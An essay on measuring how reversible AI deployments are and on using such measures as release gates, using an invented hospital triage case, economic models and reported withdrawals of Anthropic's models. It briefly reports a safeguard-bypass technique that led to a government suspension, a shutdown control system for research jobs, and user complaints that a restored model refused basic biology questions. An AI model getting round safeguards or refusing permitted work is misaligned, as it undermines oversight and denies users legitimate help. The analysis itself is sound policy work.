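# Reversibility metrics as release gates for AI: usefulness, gaming and what the tests miss

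## What a reversibility gate would measure

A reversibility gate would block the release of an AI system until its developer had shown that users could stop using it, and that its effects would stay within bounds if they did. AI companies already hold models back on other grounds, mainly how much harm a model could help someone do. A reversibility gate would add a measure of how hard it would be to go back.

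Suppose a hospital network with six emergency departments wants to adopt an AI system for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency, which its nurses have always done themselves. The system would read the nurse's notes and the patient's vital signs and assign an urgency level within seconds. The developer's accuracy figures are good. But two years later the network might find that the system underrates heart attacks in younger women, or the developer might go bankrupt, or the price might triple. The six departments would then have to sort patients without it. A reversibility gate would require the developer to show, before the network signs, how quickly and how well they could do that, and what would still be different afterwards.

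A release gate is a test that a system must pass before its developer releases it or releases it more widely. Release usually happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards for each. A gate can come before any move to the next stage. For the hospital network, the obvious place is between a pilot in one department and adoption in all six.

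Monitoring after release collects much of the same information, but later and with the opposite default. If evidence is missing, a gate keeps the system out, whereas monitoring leaves it in place while people go on arranging their work around it. Monitoring does have the large advantage of observing real use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which describes how the company meets Californian and European law, argues that many risks of harmful manipulation, including influence operations, call for monitoring after deployment rather than tests of the model before it. Dependence may be similar, because a nurse's loss of practice can't be observed until the triage system has been running for a while.

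Withdrawal means only ending access to a system. Deployment reversibility is broader: how quickly, cheaply and completely people can withdraw a deployed system and undo its effects. The network could withdraw its triage system by cancelling an account, but that would not bring back a patient whom the system had wrongly sent to the waiting room, or restore a nurse's skill at spotting a quiet, grey-faced patient after two years of reading scores off a screen.

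### Four candidate measures

All the hospital figures below are invented.

**Time to withdraw** is measured in hours between a stated start and a stated end, and the choice of end matters most. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops jobs on the company's research infrastructure, and reports 35 seconds from the decision to intervene to the halt of model output. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each research job carries an identifier and that the software generating model output checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. The delay comes from a caching layer that handles the volume of requests. The 35 seconds exclude the time that people or monitoring systems need to notice a problem and decide to act. Stopping the output more or less completes the withdrawal for a research job. In the hospital's emergency departments, output could also stop within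 a minute, but staff would still have to call in nurses, find the paper forms and re-sort the patients whom the system had already ranked. The hospital's clock should therefore stop when the last of the six departments is working safely without the system, which gives a time to withdraw of 6 hours.

**Fallback capacity** is the percentage of the pre-adoption workload that the fallback can handle to the same standard just after the AI system is withdrawn. The fallback is whatever people, tools or other systems take over the work. Here it is the regular triage staff, who sorted 1,000 patients a day across the network before adoption and manage 850 just after withdrawal, or 85%. The other 150 wait for doctors called down from the wards, whom no plan had counted on. If the metric didn't require the same standard, the staff could rush through all 1,000 patients and score 100%.

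**Transition damage**, in whatever unit the users' losses come in. It covers loss that leaves people worse off than they were before deployment, as opposed to forgone benefit, which is the mere loss of an improvement. Suppose that patients waited 12 minutes for triage before adoption, wait 5 minutes with the system, and would wait 20 minutes on average for the first 30 days after withdrawal, when waits return to 12. The damage is the 8 minutes above the old level:

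8 minutes × 1,000 patients × 30 days = 240,000 minutes, or 4,000 patient-hours.

The 7 minutes between 5 and 12 do not count. Because the sum uses a single unit, it gives an hour's delay for a sprained ankle the same weight as an hour's delay for a stroke. A hospital would therefore also want a separate count of urgent patients who waited too long.

**Residual effect** is the change in a chosen outcome between adoption and a chosen date after withdrawal. If nurses rated 8% of urgent patients too low before adoption and 10% too low six months after withdrawal, the residual effect is 2 percentage points. Neither the fallback figure nor the patient-hours would show this, because waits would have long been back to normal by then. A residual effect can also be good. For example, the nurses might have learned from the system to look for sepsis earlier. The system may not have caused the change,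 since staff turnover could produce the same 2 points in a hospital that had never bought any AI.

None of the four measures is available when the developer first applies, so they have to come from a pilot. The network could run the system in one department for six months, then remove it for a planned period (a withdrawal drill), measure what happens and scale the results up to six departments. But results taken after six months will probably make the system look easier to remove than it would be later. Dependence tends to grow as experienced nurses leave and new ones learn the job using the software. This growth, called entrenchment, makes withdrawal harder each year.

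### From measures to a decision

Besides the four measures, a gate needs a threshold for each one, a rule about evidence, someone to judge that evidence, and a consequence. OpenAI's existing gate has all of these, although it measures capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for what a model can do in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity and in AI self-improvement. The company does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model was the first to meet a Critical threshold, in cybersecurity, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. Meeting that threshold meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

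For the triage system, the invented figures and some equally invented thresholds might look like this:

| Measure | Unit | Forecast | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to withdraw | Hours until the last department works without the system | 6 | At most 12 | Pass |
| Fallback capacity | Share of the pre-adoption workload, to the same standard | 85% | At least 80% | Pass |
| Transition damage | Extra patient-hours of waiting in the first 30 days | 4,000 | At most 5,000 | Pass |
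| Residual effect | Rise in urgent patients rated too low, after six months | 2 points | At most 1 point | Fail |

The system probably passes the gate if the developer may offset a bad result in one row with good results in others, but it fails if every row must pass. Offsetting makes little sense here, because a quick switch-off does not help the patient whom an out-of-practice nurse misjudges half a year later.

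The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks. A pilot department might see 1,000 urgent patients in a month. With samples of that size before and after, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 8% and 10%, in either direction, about one time in eight. The developer could fairly reply that the nurses may not have got worse. But the developer bears the burden of proof at a gate, so an unclear result justifies a longer pilot rather than a release. The developer could present its evidence as a safety case, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as a comprehensive, structured argument about risk, backed by evidence, of a kind that other safety-critical industries already use. OpenAI is writing about training runs and calls full safety cases an aspiration. The format would better suit a claim like "these departments can work without this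 system", because a hospital can test that directly.

Someone has to judge whether a system passes. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. All of them belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act, is stricter about independence. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models and is available online from the Future of Life Institute, defines an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. By that standard, neither the triage company nor a consultant on its payroll could sign off the hospital's figures. The network is independent of the developer,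 but it has its own reasons to want a pass if it has already announced the savings.

The consequence of failing the gate should be written down before anyone sees the results. The hospital, for example, could keep the system in the pilot department and let the developer apply again once nurses there have worked regular shifts without it and their error rate has fallen. A gate also needs a rule for updates, because a system that passed in January may have changed substantially by June. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models AI releases as a mixture of cheap, reversible patches and costlier, less reversible pivots. The pivots would need a new test.

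### How far current rules go

Australia's technical standard for AI in government comes closest to a reversibility gate but falls well short of one. *Statement 35* requires agencies to roll systems out in phases, for instance to a subset of users first. *Statement 36* recommends, but does not require, a rollout and rollback strategy that protects data from corruption, and mechanisms for returning to the last stable version after a failure. Some of these mechanisms would act automatically after predefined critical failures, while people would analyse other failures and decide what to do. The last stable version is an earlier version of the same AI service, so an agency could comply in full even if no employee remembered how to do the work by hand. On the day of a first deployment, there is no earlier version to return to. Apart from protecting data, the two statements contain nothing about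 undoing a system's effects.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the EU code both address irreversibility directly, but they use it to rate harms. In the Preparedness Framework, it helps determine which capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely. A capability qualifies only if the harm it threatens meets five criteria. One is that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible remedy exists. A sudden harm that people could later repair would still meet this criterion. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A gradual loss of skill among a few hundred nurses would not qualify. These criteria may change, because OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after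 the Hugging Face breach*.

An appendix to the EU code similarly lists "difficult or impossible to reverse" among six characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic. It explains the phrase as lasting change that takes extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy, or that nobody can remedy at all. Irreversibility also affects how fast a developer must report an incident. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days when a model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The release decision, however, depends mainly on capability. Developers sort risks into measurable tiers defined by what the model can do, and may add "other suitable metrics". Those could include a reversibility measure, but the code doesn't require one.

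If the risks turn out to be unacceptable, developers who have signed the code commit to keeping the model off the market, restricting it, withdrawing it or recalling it, as necessary. But the rules on accepting a risk do not require them to show beforehand that withdrawal would work. Monitoring does not make up for this, because the code's glossary defines it as ending when the model retires from the market, which is when a residual effect would begin to show. The code also would not cover the hospital's purchase, because it applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to the AI systems that other companies build on them.

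Rating a harm and judging a deployment can lead to different release decisions. A model with alarming cyber skills is easy to withdraw when only twenty vetted testers have access, even if an attack it made possible is hard to undo. The triage system could hardly cause a catastrophe on OpenAI's scale, but after five years it might be nearly impossible to remove. A rule based only on the harm will block the cyber model and approve the triage system.

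The two Australian statements, OpenAI's capability thresholds and the EU code's rules for accepting a risk set no numerical threshold for reversibility, though some regulator may well have set one elsewhere. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is a measure of severity. Control Room's 35 seconds is a true withdrawal time, but it applies to research jobs and is not a condition of release. Raj reports that OpenAI has separate systems to take down models already serving customers, but gives no time for those.

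Turning the hospital's table into a release gate raises three objections. First, people come to depend on the systems they find most useful, so the gate may hold back the best products and pass the least useful ones. Second, a hospital may be unable to detect lasting changes in people's skills and beliefs with any measurement it could afford. Third, a developer who knows the test can build a deployment that is reversible only on paper, for example with a fallback team whose members haven't triaged a patient for a year.

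## Why the ability to withdraw a system is worth paying for

Keeping a system removable costs money. The hospital network would have to roster nurses for manual triage they would otherwise never do, run withdrawal drills, and perhaps turn down a better product because it is harder to remove. The benefit is uncertain, since the triage system may never go wrong. Anyone proposing a gate therefore needs to argue that the money is well spent and, ideally, give a rough idea of how much to spend.

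### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, which is seldom possible. Early on, when change is easy, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify stepping in. By the time the harm is plain, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

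Collingridge's example was the car. As Croy (1996) retells it in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people in 1908 could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today anyone can list the effects, but changing them is very hard. Collingridge put this down to entrenchment, meaning that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. In the hospital, however good or bad the triage system is, the bed-management software might start using its scores as input, and the local nursing school might drop its course on sorting patients by hand.

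Collingridge advised people choosing a new technology to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible, rather than rely on better forecasting. He thought they couldn't list everything that might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it. A decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage, and they can clear up that damage quickly and cheaply. Being able to switch a system off is therefore not enough. A hospital that can go back to paper in 6 hours but takes two years to notice the missed heart attacks has not made a corrigible decision.

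Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work. His other remedies included choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from error, and managing entrenchment as it grows. He also preferred many small units to a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. For the hospital network, this would favour giving each of the six departments an installation it can remove separately, rather than having all six share one central system.

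Collingridge accepted that flexibility is expensive, and Croy thinks this undermines much of his argument. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so Collingridge's advice gave no way to tell how much to spend on flexibility. The mistakes might also turn out to be rare or trivial. Croy settles for a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should be easy to correct. He applied it to teaching software, judging programs that inform a teacher's decision easier to correct than programs that make the decision, because human teachers adapt better to the unexpected. By the same reasoning, a triage system that warns the nurse and leaves the ranking to her would be easier to remove than one that does the ranking.

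### Putting a price on the option

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed how to put a value on flexibility. They considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land, where nobody can undo the development but people may later learn how much the wilderness was worth. An option that keeps the choice open therefore deserves extra credit, even from a decision-maker who isn't risk-averse. The OECD calls this credit quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

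Delay is one way to keep a choice open, and the ability to withdraw is another. Take a system that yields 10 in each of two periods if it is sound. With a probability of 0.2 it is harmful, and then it brings a net loss of 40 in each period instead. Users find out which it is by the end of period one. If they cannot withdraw it, the expected value of each period is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0

and the total is also 0. Now suppose that they can withdraw it after period one at a cost of R. Period one is still worth 0, but in period two they pay R in place of the loss of 40:

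0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × R = 8 − 0.2R

The ability to withdraw a system has value as long as R, the total loss from withdrawing it, is below 40. At 40, withdrawing the system causes as much loss as keeping it. R has to include the damage caused by the transition as well as the developer's effort in switching off a server.

The same sum gives a budget. With R at 5, the ability to withdraw is worth 0.2 × 35 = 7, so the network could spend up to 7 on rosters and drills before they cost more than they saved. The sum also partly answers Croy. If maintaining the fallback costs 2, it pays for itself whenever the probability of harm is above 2 ÷ 35, or about 6%, so the network doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 30%. It still needs a rough idea of how bad the harm could be, and Collingridge would have doubted that anyone has one early on.

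The table repeats the calculation for three probabilities of harm, with R at 5, and adds the option of waiting for a period.

| Probability of harm | Release with no way to withdraw | Release with withdrawal at a cost of 5 | Wait one period, learn the answer, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 13.5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 0.5 | 7 |

If the probability that a system turns out badly is 0.1, releasing a withdrawable system is better than waiting, because waiting gives up a first period that would probably have gone well. At 0.3, releasing the system is barely worthwhile if users can withdraw it, and not worthwhile if it is permanent. Waiting looks better still, provided that people learn something in the meantime.

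The last column assumes that waiting reveals the answer even if nobody uses the system. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher likewise assumed that information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That is plausible for a wilderness whose value biologists can go on studying, but doubtful for the triage system, because the software can't erode nurses' skills until they use it. If only use reveals the harm, waiting postpones the same gamble and leaves one fewer period to benefit from the system. The last column would then fall to 5, 0 and 0, and releasing the withdrawable system would be the best choice in every row.

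### How fast to adopt AI

Economists who have modelled the adoption of AI disagree about how fast it should happen, largely because they make different assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper gives the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that students were learning less. In the model, each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many sectors have switched, so waiting provides information about the risk.

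In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the current risk that the disaster arrives, multiplied by the probability that the sector cannot switch back and by the discounted cost of being stuck. If the sector can certainly switch back, the expected loss is zero, and there is no reason to wait once the new technology is more productive than the old one. The case for delay is stronger in sectors that are more likely to get stuck, and Acemoglu and Lensman would tax the new technology more heavily there.

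The delays can be very long. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the new technology is disastrous, an average wait of 20 years before a disaster appears, damages of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot return to the old technology. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8%, it takes almost 60. The faster technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows with its capabilities, while a short delay sacrifices little compared with its distant benefits. The published version (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024) limits this result to damages that are both large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

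If the chance of getting stuck falls from 50% to 5% and nothing else changes, their formula puts full adoption at the lower growth rate about 15 years away instead of about 43. These dates are unreliable because the inputs are guesses, but most of the delay in this illustration comes from the chance of getting stuck, which a reversibility gate would try to reduce.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. In his two-period model, a regulator discovers harm only if people adopt the system, and the more widely they adopt it, the more likely the harm is to show. The system brings a benefit b in each period and, if harmful, does damage d. The worked example above corresponds to b = 10 and d = 50, which leaves the net loss of 40. A regulator who could learn nothing would approve this system only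 if the probability of harm were below b/d, or 20%. If use reveals the harm and withdrawal is free, the limit becomes

2b ÷ (d + b) = 20 ÷ 60 = 33%

when the second period counts as much as the first. (Gans's January 2024 manuscript prints the general formula with a minus sign in the denominator, which would give 50%, but his own expression for the expected payoff leads to the plus.) Between 20% and 33%, the regulator should accept an expected loss in the first period in order to find out whether the second is worth having.

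Gans compares two ways of learning, each with and without the option to withdraw the system. The table shows how learning changes the best rate of early adoption. An optimist here is a regulator who would approve the system even if it were impossible to learn more.

| How harm comes to light | Users can withdraw | Users cannot withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
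| Through laboratory tests | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

Wider use reveals more. The pilot department saw only 1,000 urgent patients a month, too few to show whether a rise from 8% to 10% was due to chance. With 6,000 patients across six departments, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 8,000. The network could tell within about a month whether the rate had risen, but six times as many patients would have been at risk in the meantime. Gans also argues that laboratory tests are weakest when people change their behaviour in response to a system, because such tests can pick up its direct effects but not the effects of everyone adapting to it, which include dependence.

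The argument for a reversibility gate therefore also supports releasing some systems sooner. A developer who has shown that the hospital can remove the triage system should need less evidence that the system is harmless. A gate that only added delay would waste much of the value it was meant to protect. Limited release is another way to learn. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) find that simple quotas resembling regulatory sandboxes suit a regulator who is unsure what developers will learn about harm.

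Gans treats adoption as either fully reversible or fully irreversible, and Acemoglu and Lensman give each sector a fixed chance of getting stuck, so neither accounts for withdrawal getting harder with use. If it does get harder, the triage system might belong in the left-hand column of the table during its first year and in the right-hand column by its fifth. Early release would then make sense only if the network checked regularly that it could still withdraw the system.

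### Patches, pivots and a certificate

Buhai approaches reversibility through corporate finance. In his model, a firm privately observes the state of its technology and reputation, while outsiders see only the noisy results it publishes. When the state falls to a lower trigger, the firm issues a patch, such as a fine-tune or a price change. When it rises to an upper trigger, the firm makes a costlier pivot, such as moving to a new base model. Buyers adopt the product once its public reputation is good enough.

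Buhai then supposes that the firm has debt. Its shareholders may prefer to default rather than pay for an expensive pivot, in which case the lenders or another company take over. The new owner then pays what Buhai calls the takeover switching cost to bring the product into line with its own plans. He proves that the value lost because of the debt is at most the expected switching cost of the harder of the two changes, discounted back from the date of default. If this cost is $100 million, default comes in five years and the interest rate is 5%, the loss is at most $78 million. If better engineering cuts the switching cost to $20 million, the limit falls to $16 million. Debt does not affect the timing of patches if a new owner could make them for free and the firm stays clear of both a pivot and default.

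On this basis he proposes reversibility certification, which would confirm that a developer can roll back its releases in a way auditors can check, and that it can deploy and remove parts of its product separately. Evidence might include stored versions, switches for individual features and trial releases to a small share of users. Lenders could then allow certified firms more time to complete a pivot, since they have less reason to force an early default when a product is easy to realign.

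The proof shows only that certification lowers an upper bound on the loss from a financing distortion, and the actual loss may already have been well below that bound. It does not show that certification prevents harm. Buhai measures welfare as the value of the firm plus the gains of its buyers, which leaves out a patient whom the triage system wrongly sends to the waiting room. In his model, lower switching costs can lead to earlier adoption, which counts as a benefit because the model includes no harm to third parties that earlier adoption could spread. His switching cost is also the new owner's cost of changing the product, which could be close to zero even in a hospital where no nurse remembers how to triage.

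Buhai's predictions have no empirical support yet. He describes how researchers could test them, for example by checking whether heavily indebted firms time their patches differently, but leaves the data collection and estimates to later work.

He warns against "certification without teeth". In his view, a reversibility label is useful only if it rests on operational tests that predict a lower switching cost, and he names rollback time, dependency isolation and auditability. A certificate that doesn't change the switching cost doesn't change the limit on the loss either. This advice applies to a release gate better than the theorem does. The hospital would learn very little from a certificate awarded for a well-written rollback plan, but one awarded after a timed rollback would give it a rollback time to plan with. The hospital would also need the same kind of evidence about its own staff.

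### Where the argument breaks down

The worked example assumed that users always detect the harm by the end of period one and always act on it. Without those assumptions, the ability to withdraw is worth

0.2 × s × u × (40 − R)

where s is the probability that someone detects the harm in time and u is the probability that whoever is in charge then withdraws the system. If both are 0.5 and R is 5, the value drops from 7 to 1.75, and a fallback that costs 2 to maintain is no longer worth having.

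When all the harm comes before detection, s is zero. If the whole loss of 80 had occurred in period one, withdrawing the system afterwards would have saved nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that sectors able to switch back do so as soon as disaster strikes and suffer no damage, but real harm often happens before anyone can respond. If a model helps someone steal a hospital's patient records, taking the model offline does not bring the records back. Limits on what a model can do, or on who may use it, protect better in such cases, and a good reversibility score should not be used as an argument against them. Withdrawing the triage system would not help the patients it has already misjudged, but it would protect those who arrive later.

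The power to withdraw a system may also go unused. Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of 10 but bears only a quarter of the damage of 50. Running a harmful system then costs it 2.5 a period. If it would have to pay the full withdrawal cost of 5, it will leave the system running, and society will lose 40 in a period when it could have lost 5. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise expect firms to adopt too early because they bear only part of the social damage. They assume, however, that firms stop using a disastrous technology whenever they can, and note that the outcome would be even worse if firms did not. The hospital's managers might be as reluctant as the developer to withdraw the system, particularly if they would have to explain to the board why the promised savings had disappeared. A fast switch-off time is worth little unless the gate's rules also specify who can order the withdrawal,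 on what evidence, and who pays for it.

Delaying a release can also do permanent damage. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy can be irreversible too, and this applies to release gates. Croy argues that when time is short, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible course can be at least as reasonable as a more flexible one. Suppose the hospital network wants the triage system for an epidemic that will be over within a year. If the gate required a year of pilots, the system would arrive too late to help those patients. The release decision should weigh the loss from waiting against the loss from being unable to withdraw the system, and in an epidemic the loss from waiting could easily be larger. The developer could then fairly ask to release the system immediately and hold the first withdrawal drill within months, while the nurses still remember how to sort patients by hand.

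## Setting a measure that does not penalise usefulness

People are worse off when they lose a system that was helping them, so a gate that limits the loss from withdrawal also limits how much a system can help. Suppose the hospital network could switch off its triage system one evening and be back at the old waiting time of 12 minutes the next morning, with every nurse as skilled as before. The deployment would be fully reversible. But if patients had been waiting 5 minutes with the system, each would now wait 7 minutes longer, and if they had been waiting 1 minute, each would wait 11 minutes longer. A gate that measured this loss would give the better system a worse score, and would give a perfect score to a system that did nothing.

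Developers would adapt to such a rule, perhaps by leaving out the features that nurses liked best or by selling only to hospitals that would hardly use the product. The network would end up choosing among systems that staff did not find useful enough to miss.

Becoming dependent on something can also be sensible. Households with electric light stopped keeping oil lamps filled, so a power cut now leaves them with less light than households had before electricity. Very few would give up electricity for that reason. Similarly, a hospital with a reliable triage system has reason to let its manual triage team shrink, since those nurses could be treating patients. On this view, a reversibility gate would have held back electric light and would hold back the best AI systems.

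### Splitting the cost

The objection works against a cap on the total cost of withdrawal. That total has two parts. Let V be the value of the work with the system, P its value before adoption, and F its value after withdrawal. Then

V − F = (V − P) + (P − F)

where V − P is the forgone benefit and P − F is the transition damage. In the hospital example, the forgone benefit was 7 minutes per patient and the damage was 8. If the developer improves the system so that waits fall to 1 minute, the forgone benefit rises to 11 minutes, but the damage stays at 8 as long as the fallback is no worse. (If the fallback turns out better than the old way of working, the damage is zero and the whole loss is forgone benefit.)

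A cap on damage and a cap on the total can therefore lead to opposite decisions. The table compares two invented services, with costs in thousands of dollars over the first year after withdrawal.

| Service | Forgone benefit | Transition damage | Total | Cap of 50 on the total | Cap of 10 on damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 105 | Fail | Pass |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | Pass | Fail |

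Service A could be a triage system in a hospital where every nurse still sorts patients by hand once a week. Service B could be a bed-booking tool that saves a clerk a few minutes a day, but the hospital scrapped its old booking software to adopt it. The hospital would lose more benefit without A, but it would return almost to where it started. Without B, it would be worse off than before it bought the tool.

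A gate should limit damage, because damage is the only part of the withdrawal cost that refusing a release can prevent. Refusal also takes the benefit away from users. If the gate blocks A because users might one day lose 100 a year, they lose that 100 a year immediately and for certain. This holds even if, as an objector might reply, a patient who waits 20 minutes doesn't care how much of the wait counts as damage and how much as lost benefit.

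A cap on damage can still rule out a system worth having. If the hospital uses B for five years, it gains 50 before it loses 20, a net gain of 30. If it has to give B up after one year, it gains 10 and loses 20, a net loss of 10. The cap rules out B in both cases. One reason to accept this is that the gains and losses can fall on different people. The clerk saves time for five years, while the damage falls on patients waiting for a bed in the week the tool disappears.

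The split also needs a sensible baseline. Suppose the network sorted 1,000 patients a day before adoption, and the system's speed lets it accept 1,200. After withdrawal, the staff can again sort 1,000. By the definition above there is no damage, but each day 200 patients are left waiting because the staff can't sort them. A department that opened after the system arrived has no earlier level to compare with. For cases like these, a better baseline is what a similar hospital manages today without the system. That takes more work to measure, and the developer and the network would probably disagree about which hospital is similar.

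### Damage grows with use

Splitting the cost answers only part of the objection, because entrenchment makes the damage grow as staff leave and old tools lapse. If the earlier work was worth P a year and the fallback retains a share r of it, then

damage per year = P × (1 − r)

If the earlier work was worth 50 a year and the fallback retains 60% of it, the hospital gets 30 a year and loses 20 a year until it has rebuilt the fallback. Over a two-year rebuild, the total damage is 40 if nothing improves until the end, or 20 if the recovery is steady.

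Suppose that the fallback retains 95% of the earlier work after one year of use, 80% after three years and 60% after five. The yearly damage rises from 2.5 to 10 and then to 20. Under a cap of 10, the system passes after one year, only just passes after three and fails after five, although its software has not changed. The developer should therefore forecast the damage for several withdrawal dates.

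A measure based on the growth of damage still penalises usefulness to some extent, because withdrawing a more useful system will tend to do more damage. People rely heavily on a good system, and heavy use makes the old methods lapse. If nurses trust the software with only one patient in ten, they go on sorting the other nine themselves and stay in practice.

But the damage, unlike the benefit, has a limit. If the fallback has collapsed completely, the hospital loses the full 50 a year that the earlier work was worth, whether the AI system was worth 60 a year or 600. This assumes that a failed fallback is no worse than having no service, which might not be true if staff made confident mistakes.

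A more useful system also brings in more money to maintain the fallback. Suppose it costs 5 a year to keep enough nurses in practice to retain 95% of the earlier work. A system that adds 100 a year can pay for this and still leave the hospital 95 better off, while a system that adds only 4 a year can't cover it. Under a cap on damage, usefulness therefore makes the gate easier to pass, provided somebody spends the money on the fallback. The hospital network will be tempted not to, because it saves the 5 immediately and may never need the nurses.

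### Four withdrawals

Four widely reported withdrawals between 2023 and 2026 give some idea of how these losses arise in practice. Only one has been studied by comparing people who lost access with similar people who kept it, and nobody measured forgone benefit separately from damage.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it for all customers on 12 June. The US government had ordered the company that afternoon to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and the related Mythos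 5 from everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

Most Fable users could therefore go back to what they had used the week before. They lost the improvement, but three days gave them little time to dismantle their old arrangements, so the damage was probably close to zero. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If that is right, even a very large number of users can lose a system with little damage when they have only just received it. Mythos may have been harder to give up, because operators of critical infrastructure had been working with a preview version since April. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that by the end of June the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

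Fable came back on 1 July, after 19 days, with altered safeguards. The Free Press Journal reported that a new classifier, which screens requests, blocked the technique behind the order in more than 99% of cases and redirected blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* (2026) reports that within days some users were complaining that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted their coding more than before. A gate that recorded only "access restored after 19 days" would not show that the restored product was somewhat different.

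The US Department of Defense took much longer to remove Claude. Anthropic would not let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. On 6 March 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Only she could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. At the time, no other company's models were running on the Pentagon's classified systems, and CBS News' sources said that American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran.

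Later that month, a Reuters report carried by Military Times described some staff "slow-rolling" the change and others who had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers stood to lose the automated agents they had built. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, because it had built many of the platform's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool.

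These accounts show how hard it is to apply the split after the event. An analyst who used Excel before Claude and is still as quick with it has lost only the improvement. If she is slower than she was before Claude, because she has forgotten how to write the formulas or the colleague who maintained the spreadsheets has left, the difference is damage. Similarly, the part of Palantir's bill for restoring something that Maven could do before Claude is damage, while the part for fitting another company's AI is the price of getting the benefit back. Reuters's sources spoke of frustration, waste and lost productivity, any of which could come from either kind of loss. To tell them apart, someone would have had to time the analysts' work before they first used Claude.

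The migration went faster than Saunders had estimated but slower than the order required. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September, eight days after the 180 days ran out, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and Maven had moved months earlier. He added that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok far faster. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers. If Michael is right, the forgone benefit has disappeared, though the department and its suppliers still had to pay for the move. But he had every reason to call the change a success, and contractors who had spent months installing Claude had reason to call it a disaster.

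One official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That twelvefold difference doesn't measure the effect of losing Claude, since the official also complained that the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform did not let staff build agents or connect the models to their email.

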